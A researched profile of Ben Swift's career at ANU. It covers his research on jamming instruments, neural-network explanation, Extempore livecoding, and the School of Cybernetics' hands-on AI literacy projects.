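# Ben Swift: his career at the Australian National University, from computer science to the School of Cybernetics

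## Education, doctoral study and research in computer science

Ben Swift is a computer scientist, musician and teacher at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. According to the profile on his blog, he is a senior lecturer in ANU's School of Cybernetics, which studies systems of people, technology and environment. He also leads the school's Cybernetic Studio, a group that builds objects and activities to explore how technology works.

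ANU groups its schools, which are roughly equivalent to departments at other universities, into larger colleges. Swift spent the first part of his career in computer science, in what is now the School of Computing (formerly the Research School of Computer Science). In July 2021 he moved to the School of Cybernetics but stayed in the same college, as he told his students and colleagues in *Moving to the School of Cybernetics* (Swift, 2021).

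Ben Swift became interested in computer science through making music, according to his ANU staff page, *Ben Swift*. He took an undergraduate degree in mathematics and then a PhD in computer science, both at ANU. The thesis has no year in the university's repository, but the doctorate probably dates from about 2013, since papers on its subject appeared from 2010 to 2013 and Swift started as a postdoctoral researcher on 1 January 2013. In April 2020 he joined an ANU taskforce on COVID-19, where he was technical lead on turning epidemic simulation models into usable tools for Canberra's health system (Swift, 2020, *A call-up to fight covid19*). By August 2020 he was a senior lecturer and led the code/creativity/culture studio, a research group on how code shapes culture, according to his VL/HCC conference biography, *Ben Swift*.

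The online bibliography *Ben Swift* lists at least 26 papers from 2007 to 2022, on subjects as varied as sign-language translation, supercomputing and family relationships in Greek mythology. About half of them, like his doctoral research, concern music or live programming.

### The Viscotheque study

Swift's doctoral field was human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. An HCI researcher can compare two word processors by asking people to write a letter in each, then timing them, counting their mistakes and grading the letters. Swift studied jamming, or improvising music in a group, for which none of these measures means much.

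In *Chasing a Feeling*, Swift (2013) defines jamming as group improvisation in which a main motive is the feeling of doing it, rather than money, applause or a recording. He admits that the line is hard to draw, since a jazz player with a paid gig may still turn up for the thrill. But if the definition fits even some groups, it reverses the usual priorities in HCI. The user of a word processor wants a good document, and the designer tries to make writing it pleasant, whereas jamming musicians want the experience and make music to get it. A session often leaves behind nothing to grade, and counting errors does not help either, because a wrong note can lead to better music.

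Other researchers had adapted HCI's methods to music by giving players small set tasks, which are easy to score. Swift thought that jamming could not be reduced to such tasks. He pointed out that makers and players had shaped the violin using their judgement rather than a series of controlled experiments, and argued that designers of digital instruments should have the same freedom. To find out whether an instrument worked, Swift, a trained jazz guitarist, built one, let musicians jam on it, recorded them and asked what it had felt like.

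For his thesis, *The design of a smartphone-based digital musical instrument for jamming*, Swift took Viscotheque, an iPhone app, through three cycles of design and testing, each with open-ended jam sessions for local musicians. Version 1 had a very simple "process control" interface, in which the player starts, stops and alters a running stream of sound instead of playing separate notes. By version 3 the app had become a multi-touch tool for bending recorded samples, with more room for expression. Musicians tried versions 1 and 2 in single sessions, but those who tried version 3 came back several times. Because both the instrument and the trial changed, comparing the versions cannot separate the effect of a better interface from the effect of practice.

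In an early test in 2010, three groups of three performers tried the app and then commented to an interviewer while watching video of themselves, according to *Mutual Engagement in Mobile Music* (2010), a blog post about a talk Swift gave at ANU that April. *Engagement Networks in Social Music-making* (Swift, Gardner and Riddell, 2010), apparently based on the same test, reported three kinds of engagement: individual, unilateral and bilateral. These terms presumably refer to a player absorbed in their own sound, a player who follows another without getting a response, and two players who respond to each other. The paper suggested treating a jam as a network of such links. With so few players, the results provide terms for describing sessions but little evidence of how often each kind of engagement occurs.

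The instrument in *Chasing a Feeling* matches the thesis's version 3. Its screen had four zones, each tied to a one-bar loop of a single instrument (guitar, piano, drums or percussion). One finger in a zone started the loop, and lifting the last finger stopped it at once. Further touches changed the sound:

| Fingers on the screen | What dragging them did |
|---|---|
| One | Moved a low-pass filter, which dulls a sound by cutting its high frequencies |
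| Two | Changed the volume and the playback speed |
| Three | Shifted the pitch |

Swift gave the loops different tempos, accents and keys so that they would clash unless the players worked to bring them together. The phones sent finger positions over wifi to a laptop, which produced all the sound and played it through one set of speakers. The laptop ran Impromptu, a program by Andrew Sorensen, with whom Swift later developed the livecoding environment Extempore. No player could alter another's sound. A large screen showed everyone's finger positions in different colours, but nobody had a separate speaker for their own part.

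Twelve musicians from the university's music school took part in four fixed groups of three. Each group played four sessions over four weeks. The musicians' main instruments were guitar, piano or voice. All had classical training but also knew how to jam. Swift did not teach them to use the app or set them a goal. He logged every touch, filmed the sessions and collected about eight hours of group interviews.

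Much of the playing was chaotic. Swift describes good moments as tending to begin when one player found a compelling sound and the other two tried to fit theirs to it. Sometimes the first sound disappeared before they could, perhaps because its player got bored or could not hold it. If they succeeded, the groove might last for up to a minute before it dissolved or collapsed. In the interviews, the musicians described these moments much as musicians describe a good jam on ordinary instruments. One wanted to "just bottle this right now", and another compared the feeling to playing with other people in the past. A third found one session much freer than the previous week's, which had been "more of a puzzle". This change would not have been visible in a single session. At times the players were also frustrated with the interface, with their own failure to make the sound they wanted, and with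 partners who would not listen.

It is less clear who controlled the sound. The musicians said they consciously tried to match one another, yet one said of a good stretch, "I wasn't even *trying* to make it work", and another remembered the parts fitting together by accident. In the thesis, Swift describes agency (who or what is acting) as complicated. The design may have contributed to this, because three heavily processed loops came out of the same speakers and a player could easily lose track of which was whose. *Mutual Engagement in Mobile Music* had already proposed giving each phone a recognisable sound for this reason.

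In *Becoming-sound*, a paper for the HCI conference CHI, Swift (2012) applied two philosophical ideas from thinkers such as Gilles Deleuze and Brian Massumi to the same material. Affect, roughly, is intensity that people feel in the body before they name it as an emotion. An assemblage is a temporary whole of people and things whose powers depend on how they combine. On this view, the musician, the phone, the loop and the room produce the jam together, and it makes less sense to ask which of them was in charge. The vocabulary fits what the players reported, but it would fit almost any successful jam, so it does not help to decide whether Viscotheque is a good instrument.

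The logs gave Swift evidence that did not depend on anyone's choice of words, but he again faced the problem of measurement. A program that learns to predict good jamming needs examples that someone has already scored, and nobody had a trustworthy score for how a stretch of playing felt. In *Chasing a Feeling*, Swift listed four ways forward: scores from expert listeners, closer analysis of the interviews, sensors on the players' bodies, and unsupervised learning, which groups data by similarity without any scores and leaves the researcher to work out what the groups mean. The thesis includes a detailed analysis of the touch data and a machine-learning search for patterns in it. A researcher can use such patterns to tell that people handled the screen differently at different times, but must relate them to what the players said to tell whether one way felt better.

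Swift acknowledged the trial's main weakness, which was that without a control group he could not say what caused the good moments. The twelve participants were trained musicians who already liked to jam, and they might have had such moments with almost any responsive instrument. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because three people who had just enjoyed themselves were talking in front of one another, and a few excerpts from eight hours cannot show how common the enthusiasm was. The study supports the narrower conclusion that musicians new to the instrument, with mismatched loops and no instructions, reached something they recognised as the pleasure of jamming within four weeks. Swift left non-musicians and longer periods to later studies.

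As a postdoctoral researcher, he kept working on touch-screen ensembles with Charles Martin and Henry Gardner. In *Tracking Ensemble Performance on Touch-Screens with Gesture Classification and Transition Matrices* (2020), which they first presented at a conference in 2015, they sorted players' touches into types of gesture. They then tracked the group's playing with transition matrices, tables of how often one type of gesture follows another.

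### Explaining neural networks, with Kieran Browne

By 2018 Swift was also publishing on artificial intelligence with Kieran Browne, a doctoral student. In his thesis, *Neurological Metaphor in Deep Learning*, Browne (2022) examined the habit of describing deep learning systems as if they were brains, and looked for alternatives. Swift (2023) marked Browne's graduation in *Congrats Dr. Kieran Browne*, praising him for having interesting things to say and for building interesting things.

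Their subject was the deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a great many numerical weights arranged in layers. Its builders can read every weight and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In a 2018 chapter with Henry Gardner, Browne and Swift had written about how hard it is to draw such networks. Diagrams of nodes and connecting lines were already hard to read in the 1990s, and by 2020 one Microsoft language model had 17 billion weights.

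In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift turned from pictures to verbal explanations. They started from a 2018 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, made with European data-protection law in mind. Under this proposal, a bank whose software refuses someone a loan need only tell them the smallest change that would have altered the result, without showing them how the software works. For example, it might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Such counterfactual explanations fit what the AI researcher Tim Miller had found in studies of how people explain things to each other. People compare what happened with something that did not happen, pick out a few causes, and suit the explanation to the listener.

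The trouble is that researchers had been doing the same calculation since 2014 for quite another purpose. They made adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes so slight that a person cannot see them, but which cause a network to give a confident wrong answer. Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the network's answer to it, and *f* for the network. Both techniques look for a new input *x′* that solves

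$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

where *d* measures how far the new input is from the old one. In words: find the nearest input that gets the different answer *y′*. For the loan, *x* is the application with an income of £30,000, *y* is a refusal, and *x′* is the same application with £45,000. Now let *x* be a photograph that the network labels "building", and let *y′* be "car". The calculation returns a list of altered pixel values. It may be perfectly true that the label would have changed if certain pixels had been slightly redder, but nobody who hears this understands the decision any better. Browne and Swift wanted to know why one formula enlightens in the first case and baffles in the second.

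Wachter and her colleagues had noticed the overlap and gave two reasons for the difference. The first was the choice of *d*, since work on adversarial examples usually spreads tiny changes over many pixels, whereas a good explanation should change only a few things. Browne and Swift agreed that fewer changes are better, but replied that other researchers had fooled networks by changing one visible pixel, and that this explained nothing either. The second reason was that doctored images are not "possible worlds", since no camera would produce them. Browne and Swift replied that people live among manipulated images, and that adversarial pictures can still fool a network after someone prints and photographs them.

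Browne and Swift's own answer was semantics, by which they meant the relation between a sign and what it stands for. An applicant knows what "income" means, but the redness of pixel 5,000 means nothing to a person, and the features someone would look for in a picture of a building are spread across thousands of pixels. Mathematically, there is no such difference, because incomes and ages are just lists of numbers, as pixel values are. Browne and Swift concluded that a cleverer calculation cannot supply an explanation when the inputs mean nothing to the person receiving it. They also distinguished explaining a decision from justifying it. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have been accepted had their race been different, it explains the refusal well but also gives good grounds for overturning it.

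This deals well with the two rival accounts, but it may not be the whole difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that can be checked against the world from decisions that themselves create a fact, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Labelling a doctored photograph of a building "car" is a mistake, because the photograph still shows a building. Giving a loan to the applicant on £45,000 involves no error, whatever the inputs mean, so it lacks part of what makes adversarial examples puzzling. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) also compares the two techniques. It appeared in September, three months before Browne and Swift's paper, so it is parallel work and not a reply.

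Feeding networks only meaningful inputs would solve the problem but give up their main advantage, the ability to work on raw data. Browne and Swift therefore looked to the hidden layers between input and output. In an invented example, if researchers knew that a certain hidden neuron responded to hubcaps, they could say that the network answered "building" because this neuron's activity was 0.32, and that at 0.87 it would have answered "car". The evidence for such neurons was mixed in 2020. Chris Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Meaning might also lie in combinations of neurons, of which there are endlessly many.

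Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find large numbers of those combinations in language models. Many have a meaning that people can name, and researchers have shown that turning one up or down changes what the model writes. This is close in kind to the hubcap sentence and answers part of the paper's challenge, but it does not settle how far to trust the names. Browne and Swift's test for whether a neuron means "whiskers" was how reliably its activity goes with whiskers, and a name that fits the strongest examples can fail on the weaker ones.

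## Livecoding and the Extempore software with Andrew Sorensen

Swift also improvises with code, a practice called livecoding. Livecoders make music or visuals by writing and changing a program while it runs, usually projecting the code so the audience can read it. Mark Guzdial called livecoding "a jam session on laptops" in *Trip Report on Dagstuhl Seminar on Live Coding*. By January 2019, Swift was collecting photographs from a decade of livecoding gigs.

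*Programming With Time* (Sorensen and Gardner, 2010) illustrates livecoding with an invented duet. A violinist waits while a livecoder types one line on an empty screen. A soft synthetic sound begins, and the violinist improvises over it. The livecoder then writes a function called "chords". Each time it runs, the function plays a chord, picks the next one from a short list and schedules its own next call for four beats later, so the harmony continues by itself. While it plays, the livecoder edits the text to add a new chord and let each chord last either three or six beats. The edits can't be heard yet, because the computer is still running the old version. The livecoder waits for a suitable moment in the violin part and sends the new version. The computer runs it at the next scheduled call, and the music changes without a gap.

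Livecoders call this technique temporal recursion. The Extempore documentation explains how to keep it in time, and a small function in the same style looks like this:

```
(define pulse
  (lambda (time)
    (play-note time synth 48 90 11025)
    (callback (+ time 20000) 'pulse (+ time 22050))))

(pulse (now))
```

Extempore usually counts time in audio samples, at 44,100 per second. The third line plays a note of pitch 48 and loudness 90 for a quarter of a second. The next note is due 22,050 samples (half a second) after this one, but the function calls itself after 20,000, which leaves the computer about 46 milliseconds to prepare. Each call passes the exact time of the next note to the next call. If each call read the clock instead, small delays would add up and the beat would drift. A performer who replaced 48 with `(random 48 72)` and sent the function again would keep the pulse but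 get unpredictable pitches.

Temporal recursion is older than Extempore. McCartney (2013) found it in the 1996 version of his own music system, SuperCollider.

### What Extempore does differently

Andrew Sorensen, who created Extempore, is an artist, programmer and computer scientist. He told InfoQ that he had missed performing when he made music with computers, because he prepared everything in advance, and that programming live made it a performance again. He first wrote Impromptu, the program behind Swift's Viscotheque, and then Extempore. According to TOPLAP's *Extempore developments and new tutorials*, he considered Extempore ready for wider use in 2013, after two years of development.

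The main difference is how much of the program a performer can change. Digital sound needs tens of thousands of new numbers every second, so programmers usually compile the code that produces them, translating it in advance into the processor's own instructions. In a conventional live system, a performer can choose which note a compiled synthesiser plays but cannot rewrite the synthesiser without stopping.

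Extempore compiles code during the performance. Its two languages are Scheme, which suits notes and scheduling, and xtlang, which gives the programmer direct control of memory, as C does. When a performer sends an xtlang function, Extempore uses the LLVM compiler toolkit to turn it into machine code and swaps it into the running program, so the performer can change the low-level sound libraries too. Sorensen and Gardner (2017) explain this idea in *Systems level liveness with extempore*, and describe how code can "bubble up" from a library into the text that the performer is editing. In his ANU thesis, *Extempore*, Sorensen presents the system as an answer to what a language for both low-level and live programming would look like.

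Swift wrote neither of these works, and the design is Sorensen's. The Extempore repository carries Sorensen's copyright notice but lists both men as the core team. It also credits others, including Jim Kuhn for speed improvements, but gives no breakdown of who wrote which code. The Extempore page on Launchpad, a site for software projects, lists Swift as maintainer.

Swift's part is easier to see in the work that helps other people use Extempore. He moved the documentation to its own website and wrote tutorials on topics such as sound files, rhythm patterns and exchanging messages with other music software. He answers users on the mailing list and set up automatic tests for several operating systems. He also wrote a plugin that connects the text editor Sublime Text to Extempore. In *OSCON 2014 Theme Song* (2014), a programmer describes hearing Sorensen's keynote at a software conference,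 downloading Extempore in a hotel room that night and failing to play the keynote's code, which relied on some unstated set-up. The programmer got the code working after searching the documentation and mailing list, and did all the testing with Swift's plugin.

### The performance between Germany and California

In September 2013 Swift and Sorensen played a duet for two audiences, with Swift at VL/HCC, a programming conference in San Jose, and Sorensen at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Musicians who play over the internet usually send each other sound, which arrives late, and even a short delay makes it hard to keep a beat. Swift and Sorensen sent source code instead, as Swift, Gardner and Sorensen (2014) explain in *Networked Livecoding at VL/HCC 2013*.

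Each man ran Extempore on his own computer. Whenever either sent a piece of code, both computers ran it, so each produced the whole duet. Since livecoders schedule notes slightly ahead, a network delay did not matter as long as the code arrived before its notes were due, and the two parts could line up to the exact sample at each site. A plugin for the text editor Emacs copied each player's typing to the other screen, so both audiences could read both programs. The connection ran through a server that Swift owned in Canberra, because hotel networks rarely give a laptop an address that outside computers can reach. Going through Canberra was a long detour between California and Germany, but tests showed that it was fast enough.

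Sending code also gave the players more freedom than sending MIDI, the usual digital format for musical notes. A MIDI message can specify a note's pitch, loudness and length, but the receiving computer must already have an instrument to play it. With code, Swift or Sorensen could send a new synthesiser as text and then the notes for it.

The method's weakness is that the two computers have to match. Code that needs a sound file will fail on a computer that lacks it, and a program that runs smoothly on a server may make a laptop stutter. Random choices will also usually differ between the sites, so the audiences hear slightly different music. Swift and his co-authors present these as general limits and do not report that any of them spoiled the duet, which they call a great success. They were judging their own work, but they also quote Guzdial, who was in the audience at Dagstuhl and called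 it "an amazing duet". Schloss Dagstuhl's summary of the seminar also lists the performance.

### Showing and steering a running program

A livecoder's screen shows the program but not everything it is doing, such as which step of a rhythm has just played. In *Visual code annotations for cyberphysical programming* (2013), Swift, Sorensen and colleagues addressed this by laying graphics over the code in Emacs. Swift returned to the problem in a 2019 post, *On livecoding annotations and visualisations*, after reading an interactive essay by Charlie Roberts, creator of the music-coding environment Gibber.

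Swift liked Roberts's displays but found that many of them failed while he was editing the code. He thought the cause was more fundamental than bugs. The 2013 paper had distinguished the "state of the world" from the "state of the code". Suppose a performer has typed half of a new rhythm but has not yet sent it. The speakers are still playing the old rhythm, so a marker that moves along the text in time with the music no longer has the right text to follow. Swift starts his sets from an empty screen, so his code is half-finished much of the time. He thought the most practical solution was to switch off the display for whichever expression the performer is editing, but he expected this to be annoying because he edits constantly.

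He was keener on using displays to preview a change. Roberts's essay included the expression `Euclid(9, 16)`, which spreads nine beats as evenly as possible over sixteen steps, and showed the result, 1010110101011010, beside it. Swift could read such a row and hear the rhythm in his head. A performer could therefore try different numbers silently and send only the pattern that looked right, much as a DJ checks the next track in one headphone. His own set-up could not yet show such previews.

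The same ability to change a program without stopping it might help scientists, whose simulations can run for a long time on expensive machines. Normally they have to stop a simulation, change the code, compile it again and start over. In *Live Programming in Scientific Simulation* (2015), Swift, Sorensen and colleagues tried livecoding on a simulation of plasma, a gas of charged particles. They started from code that co-author Viktor Decyk of the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed. At each step, the code adds up the particles' charge on a grid, calculates the resulting electric field and uses it to move the particles.

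The team left the routines for these three tasks in C but rewrote the calling loop in Extempore. They could then add a live picture of the particles without losing the simulation's state, and apply an external electric field and watch the particles respond. They also replaced the charge routine with a more accurate one, which spread each particle's charge over three grid points instead of two.

To measure the cost, they timed a simulation of 144 million particles on a small cluster:

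| Processor cores | C alone | Extempore calling C routines | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,574 s | 1,608 s | 34 s (2.2%) |
| 16 | 834 s | 858 s | 24 s (2.9%) |
| 32 | 482 s | 496 s | 14 s (2.9%) |

Swift and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to a start-up delay of about 20 seconds. A fixed delay would be the same in every row, though, so part of the extra time probably grows with each core's workload. The extra time is small either way, but C was still doing the heavy calculation. Programs written entirely in Extempore took 1.25 and 1.5 times as long as C in two standard tests. The paper shows that scientists could steer a simulation this way with little slowdown, but not that doing so leads to discoveries, which Swift and colleagues offer as a prospect. Swift and Sorensen followed it up in 2016 by mentoring JPenington's *Extempore*, a student project in Google's Summer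 of Code that aimed to apply the method to fluid dynamics.

In *Disruption and creativity in live coding* (Attanayake, Swift and colleagues, 2020), the team added an intelligent agent with two modes to a livecoding system. As a recommender, it wrote a suggested change into the performer's editor on request but did not run it. As a disruptor, it changed the code and ran it immediately, altering the music without the performer's consent. Six livecoders tried both modes, and their responses suggested that they preferred the disruptor for making their performances more creative. This fits Swift's earlier view that a wrong note can improve a jam, but six people is a very small sample, and performers may prefer the disruptor even if audiences don't hear better music.

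### Performances and the computer music community

In *Innovation ACT 2015 Launch*, Swift (2015) recalls playing a set of about 90 minutes to open a Canberra entrepreneurship programme. He reused a synthesiser line from an earlier session that was part gig and part research, because he liked it and wanted to play it to a "proper" audience.

In February 2020 Swift performed at the algorave, a dance party with livecoded music, at the International Conference on Live Coding (ICLC) in Limerick, Ireland. The organisers also invited him to run an Extempore workshop (Swift, 2020, *Reimagine Fellowship UK trip report*). On the same trip he made music with Sam Aaron, who created the livecoding program Sonic Pi. In May 2024 he played at Shanghai Concert Hall for that year's ICLC.

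## The School of Cybernetics and the Cybernetic Studio

Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals through feedback. Such a system acts, senses what has changed, and adjusts, as a sailor does when correcting a boat's course. The field takes its name from the Greek word for steering.

On 11 May 2021 Swift announced that he had accepted a job in ANU's new School of Cybernetics, directed by its founder, Genevieve Bell. He moved that July, after finishing his semester's teaching. Swift wrote that his mix of computer science and music had always been "cybernetics-adjacent", and that he was excited to design new kinds of teaching while the school was still working out what it should be. He stressed that no problem in the School of Computing had caused him to leave.

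In *Livecoder-in-the-club as a system*, published that November, Swift (2021) applied the field's ideas to a livecoding gig, something he knew well. He described four stocks, or reservoirs: "brain juice" (his mental energy), code, music and good vibes in the room. Typing turns brain juice into code, the code produces music, and the music produces good vibes. The crowd's enjoyment then restores some of his energy, completing a feedback loop.

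To decide what to change, Swift used the systems thinker Donella Meadows's ranking of twelve kinds of intervention by how much effect they tend to have. A good night's sleep ranks low because it only enlarges a stock. Swift placed practice and a better code editor one step higher because they speed up the flow from energy to code. Showing the dancers a live reading of his brain activity would rank higher still because it would add a new flow of information. Changing the system's goal, such as why people come to a club, ranks near the top.

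His Viscotheque papers had described how musicians, phones and sounds combine, and Meadows's list added a way to ask where effort would make the most difference. But the ranking is hers, and Swift had no measurements of energy or vibes to test it with. The placement of some changes is also debatable. Swift matched faster coding to the entry on the *structure* of stocks and flows, but typing faster changes only a rate, which arguably belongs with the "constants, parameters, numbers" at the bottom of the list. Swift called the model an oversimplification. He also warned that leverage magnifies bad changes as well as good ones, a particular danger for programmers because software lets them produce large effects with little effort.

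Swift joined the school's educational experiences team as an ordinary member. An author note at Startup Daily, probably from about 2021, lists him as the team's lead. His author entry at Times Higher Education, dated October 2022, lists him as Cybernetic Studio lead, but the site may have updated the wording later, so the entry does not show when he took over. He is now a senior lecturer and leader of the Studio, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' 2026 list of research supervisors. The school's undated brochure, *Cybernetic Studio*, also names him as convenor of the PhD program. His ANU School of Computing page is out of date. It lists him as a senior lecturer in that school and, further down, as a "Senior Educational Experiences Designer" in Cybernetics. The college has also changed its name, from the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics to the College of Systems and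 Society.

### The Studio and Human-Scale AI

The Cybernetic Studio was active nearly a year before its public launch. In November 2024 it hosted a workshop for ANU alumni on games that use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text that produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In one game, from *LLM Parlour Games for Overeducated Wankers* (Swift, 2024), each player puts a phrase in a hat. The LLM then picks, for example, the most ambiguous phrase or the best name for a cat, and players score points based on its choices. Participants also designed their own games, and Swift wanted them to think about what LLMs are good and bad at.

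Swift launched the Studio publicly on 15 October 2025 at SXSW Sydney, a technology and culture festival. Catherine Ball and his colleague Matthew Holt took part, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Insights from our time at SXSW Sydney 2025* (2025). The launch project was Human-Scale AI, which is also the Studio's theme for 2025 and 2026. People can watch the beads move on an abacus but can't see a phone calculate, so Swift wants to slow computation down and enlarge it until they can follow it with their own senses. On the Studio's page at the ANU School of Cybernetics, he claims that even a glimpse of this kind helps people decide how to take part in computing and when not to.

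In his announcement, *Cybernetic Studio Launch @ SXSW Sydney*, Swift (2025) wrote that everyone should have mental models of AI that "aren't just anthropomorphic vibes" about what it wants or thinks. He suspected that people understand a computation differently when they can touch it, but said it was the Studio's job to find out whether they do.

Swift also mentions safety in his welcome message on the Studio's page, writing that the Studio helps organisations design for "safety, sustainability, and accountability" and that cybernetics can help humanity towards safe and equitable futures. He does not define safety or name particular dangers of AI, so he is stating a general aim rather than a position on AI risk. The school reprints the message in the brochure, which offers partnerships costing from $25,000 to $150,000.

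### The Perceptron Apparatus

The Perceptron Apparatus is a round wooden table, 1.2 metres across, on which people run a small neural network by hand. Swift's online walkthrough, *Perceptron apparatus* (2026), presents it as an object from an imaginary world that has lost the digital computer but kept the mathematics of neural networks. Sam Shellard built it at a University of Canberra workshop. It has five rings of brass sliders, which hold the network's numbers, and a circular slide rule for multiplying.

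To classify a handwritten digit, visitors divide it into a grid of 6 × 6 squares and set one slider for each. The network has these 36 inputs, six hidden neurons and ten outputs, one for each digit. Write $x_i$ for the value of square $i$, $b_{ij}$ for the weight between square $i$ and hidden neuron $j$, and $d_{jk}$ for the weight between hidden neuron $j$ and digit $k$. The visitors calculate

$$h_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_{i=1}^{36} x_i b_{ij}\Big), \qquad o_k = \sum_{j=1}^{6} h_j d_{jk}$$

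and the answer is the digit with the largest $o_k$. In words, they multiply every square by its weight for the first hidden neuron, add up the results and replace a negative total with zero. They repeat this for the other five hidden neurons, then combine the six values in a similar way to get a score for each digit. The slide rule turns each multiplication into an addition of distances, since $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$.

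Classifying one digit takes 276 multiplications. In *Perceptron Apparatus*, the ANU School of Cybernetics estimates that each takes about ten seconds, or 46 minutes in total. It also estimates that the table would need around six billion years to do what a current Nvidia data-centre chip does in one second. Visitors can also use the table with different weights to classify animals from facts such as whether they have feathers, or to guess the next letter of a word from the previous three.

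The table shows the arithmetic, but the arithmetic is only part of what puzzles people about neural networks. Visitors do not see the network learn, because an ordinary computer found the weights in advance from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also cannot find out what a hidden neuron stands for by moving a slider. Browne and Swift raised this problem in 2020, arguing that numbers explain a decision only if they mean something to the person receiving the explanation. The demonstration also gives little idea of how accurate such a small network is. Swift says accuracy was never the point, and his online version offers five sample digits, all of which the network classifies correctly.

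### PANIC!

In 2022, Swift and Adrian Schmidt made PANIC! (Playground AI Network for Interactive Creativity), which connects generative AI models in a loop. A visitor types a prompt, one model turns it into a picture, and another writes a caption for the picture. The caption becomes the next prompt, and the cycle continues without further human input. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Panic* (2022) describes the original version, in which a model called Prompt Parrot first expanded the visitor's prompt.

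Visitors can choose which models to connect and watch the meaning change as it moves across a wall of displays, as in the game of telephone. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PANIC!*, the work went to SXSW Sydney in 2024 and to NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, in 2025. It is now a permanent installation in the Studio.

Swift and his colleague Sungyeon Hong, who trained in mathematics and physics, studied the drift in *Semantic topologies in the recursive application of generative AI models* (2025). They converted each picture and caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that places items with similar meanings close together. Each run of the loop became a trail of points, in which they looked for clusters and other shapes.

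One of their tools was persistent homology. Imagine a small ball around every point, with all the balls growing at the same rate. As they start to overlap, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A feature that lasts while the balls grow a great deal probably belongs to the real shape of the trail, whereas a brief one may be noise. If feature $i$ lasts for a length $\ell_i$, a measure called persistence entropy summarises the whole set:

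$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

It is low when a few features far outlast the rest, and high when many last about equally long.

Different models and starting prompts produced different trails. *Playing Telephone with AI* (2025), the ANU School of Cybernetics' account of the same research, adds that outputs sometimes formed tight clusters, which suggests that certain models tend towards certain themes. In some cases the entropy values had two peaks. The school takes this to mean that the system moves back and forth between an ordered state and a more chaotic one. But if each run supplies one value, the peaks could also mean that some runs become ordered and others stay chaotic, with no run switching between the two. The paper itself calls the analysis preliminary.

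Other researchers ran a similar loop for 100 rounds and found that it drifted towards generic pictures, as Scimex reported in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. This result fits the clusters in PANIC! better than it fits the wandering.

### LLMs Unplugged

At the wooden table people only use a trained network, but in LLMs Unplugged they also train a model themselves. The activity, which Swift called My First LM at the Studio's launch, needs only paper, pens and dice. Participants build a bigram model, the simplest kind of language model, which picks each word from counts of what followed the previous word. Swift (2025), in *LLMs Unplugged*, sets out the steps, which work as follows on a very short training text:

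> The cat sat on the mat. The cat saw the dog. The cat left the mat.

Participants go through the text and tally which word follows which. After "the", "cat" appears three times, "mat" twice and "dog" once. They then share out the faces of a six-sided die in the same proportions:

| Word after "the" | Count | Probability | Die roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3/6 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| mat | 2 | 2/6 | 4 or 5 |
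| dog | 1 | 1/6 | 6 |

Suppose they start with "the" and roll a 2, which gives "cat". In the text, "sat", "saw" and "left" each follow "cat" once, so each gets two faces of the die. A 5 gives "left", and only "the" follows "left". A 6 then gives "dog", and only a full stop follows "dog". The model has produced "The cat left the dog", a good sentence that is not in the training text. Other rolls produce nonsense such as "The cat saw the cat sat on the cat left the mat", because each choice depends only on the previous word. Swift uses this nonsense to start a discussion of what larger models do differently.

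The Studio also prints ready-made models as hardback books, with volumes based on *Frankenstein*, Tim Winton's *Cloudstreet* and the works of Ernest Hemingway. In the *Frankenstein* model, a reader who reaches "abandoned" rolls a ten-sided die: 1 to 3 gives a comma, 4 to 6 "his", 7 to 9 "me", and 10 means roll again. A trigram edition, which uses the previous two words, produces more coherent text but is much thicker.

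The method dates back at least to 1948, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English from frequency tables. Swift took the "unplugged" approach from CS Unplugged, a project that teaches computer science without computers. *Large Language MadLibs*, by Fasiang and Long, presents a similar dice-based course, in which high-school students first choose words without context and then see how context improves the story.

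More than 400 people have taken part, from primary-school students to senior public servants, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *LLMs Unplugged*. Venues include Brimbank Tech School in Victoria and Duffy Primary School, where about 35 Year 5 students sorted paper words into buckets instead of filling in a grid. At an ANU programme for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander high-school students, participants worked with Luritja and English versions of a poem by the Luritja poet Matt Heffernan. Models trained on the Luritja version wrote in Luritja, according to the School's *Luritja resampled*. When the group added *The Cat in the Hat* to the English version, the output mixed Dr Seuss's phrases with Heffernan's. The exercise shows why LLMs do badly in languages that are scarce in their training data.

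There is less evidence of how much people learn. Swift (2026) presented the teaching resources in *LLMs Unplugged*, an eight-page paper for the Australasian Computing Education Conference. The school's reports on the workshops rely on the impressions of those who ran them. In one, *The computer-free guide to computer science and large language models*, facilitator Cole Cooney consistently sees participants grow more confident. In another, *How AI writes stories at Duffy Primary*, the organisers say that Year 5 students asked why the model produces nonsense and where its creativity comes from. These are good signs, but they don't show how well participants understood the material. In the school's supervisor list, Swift proposes a PhD project to evaluate how well the activities build AI literacy.

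A bigram model and an LLM both learn from text which words are likely to come next, then choose one, add it and repeat. Both can therefore write fluent sentences that nobody has written before, whether or not they are true. The school overstates the similarity when it claims that training is "just counting" and that the difference between the paper grid and OpenAI's GPT-4 is "scale, not sorcery". GPT-4 involves no sorcery, but it differs from the grid in more than scale.

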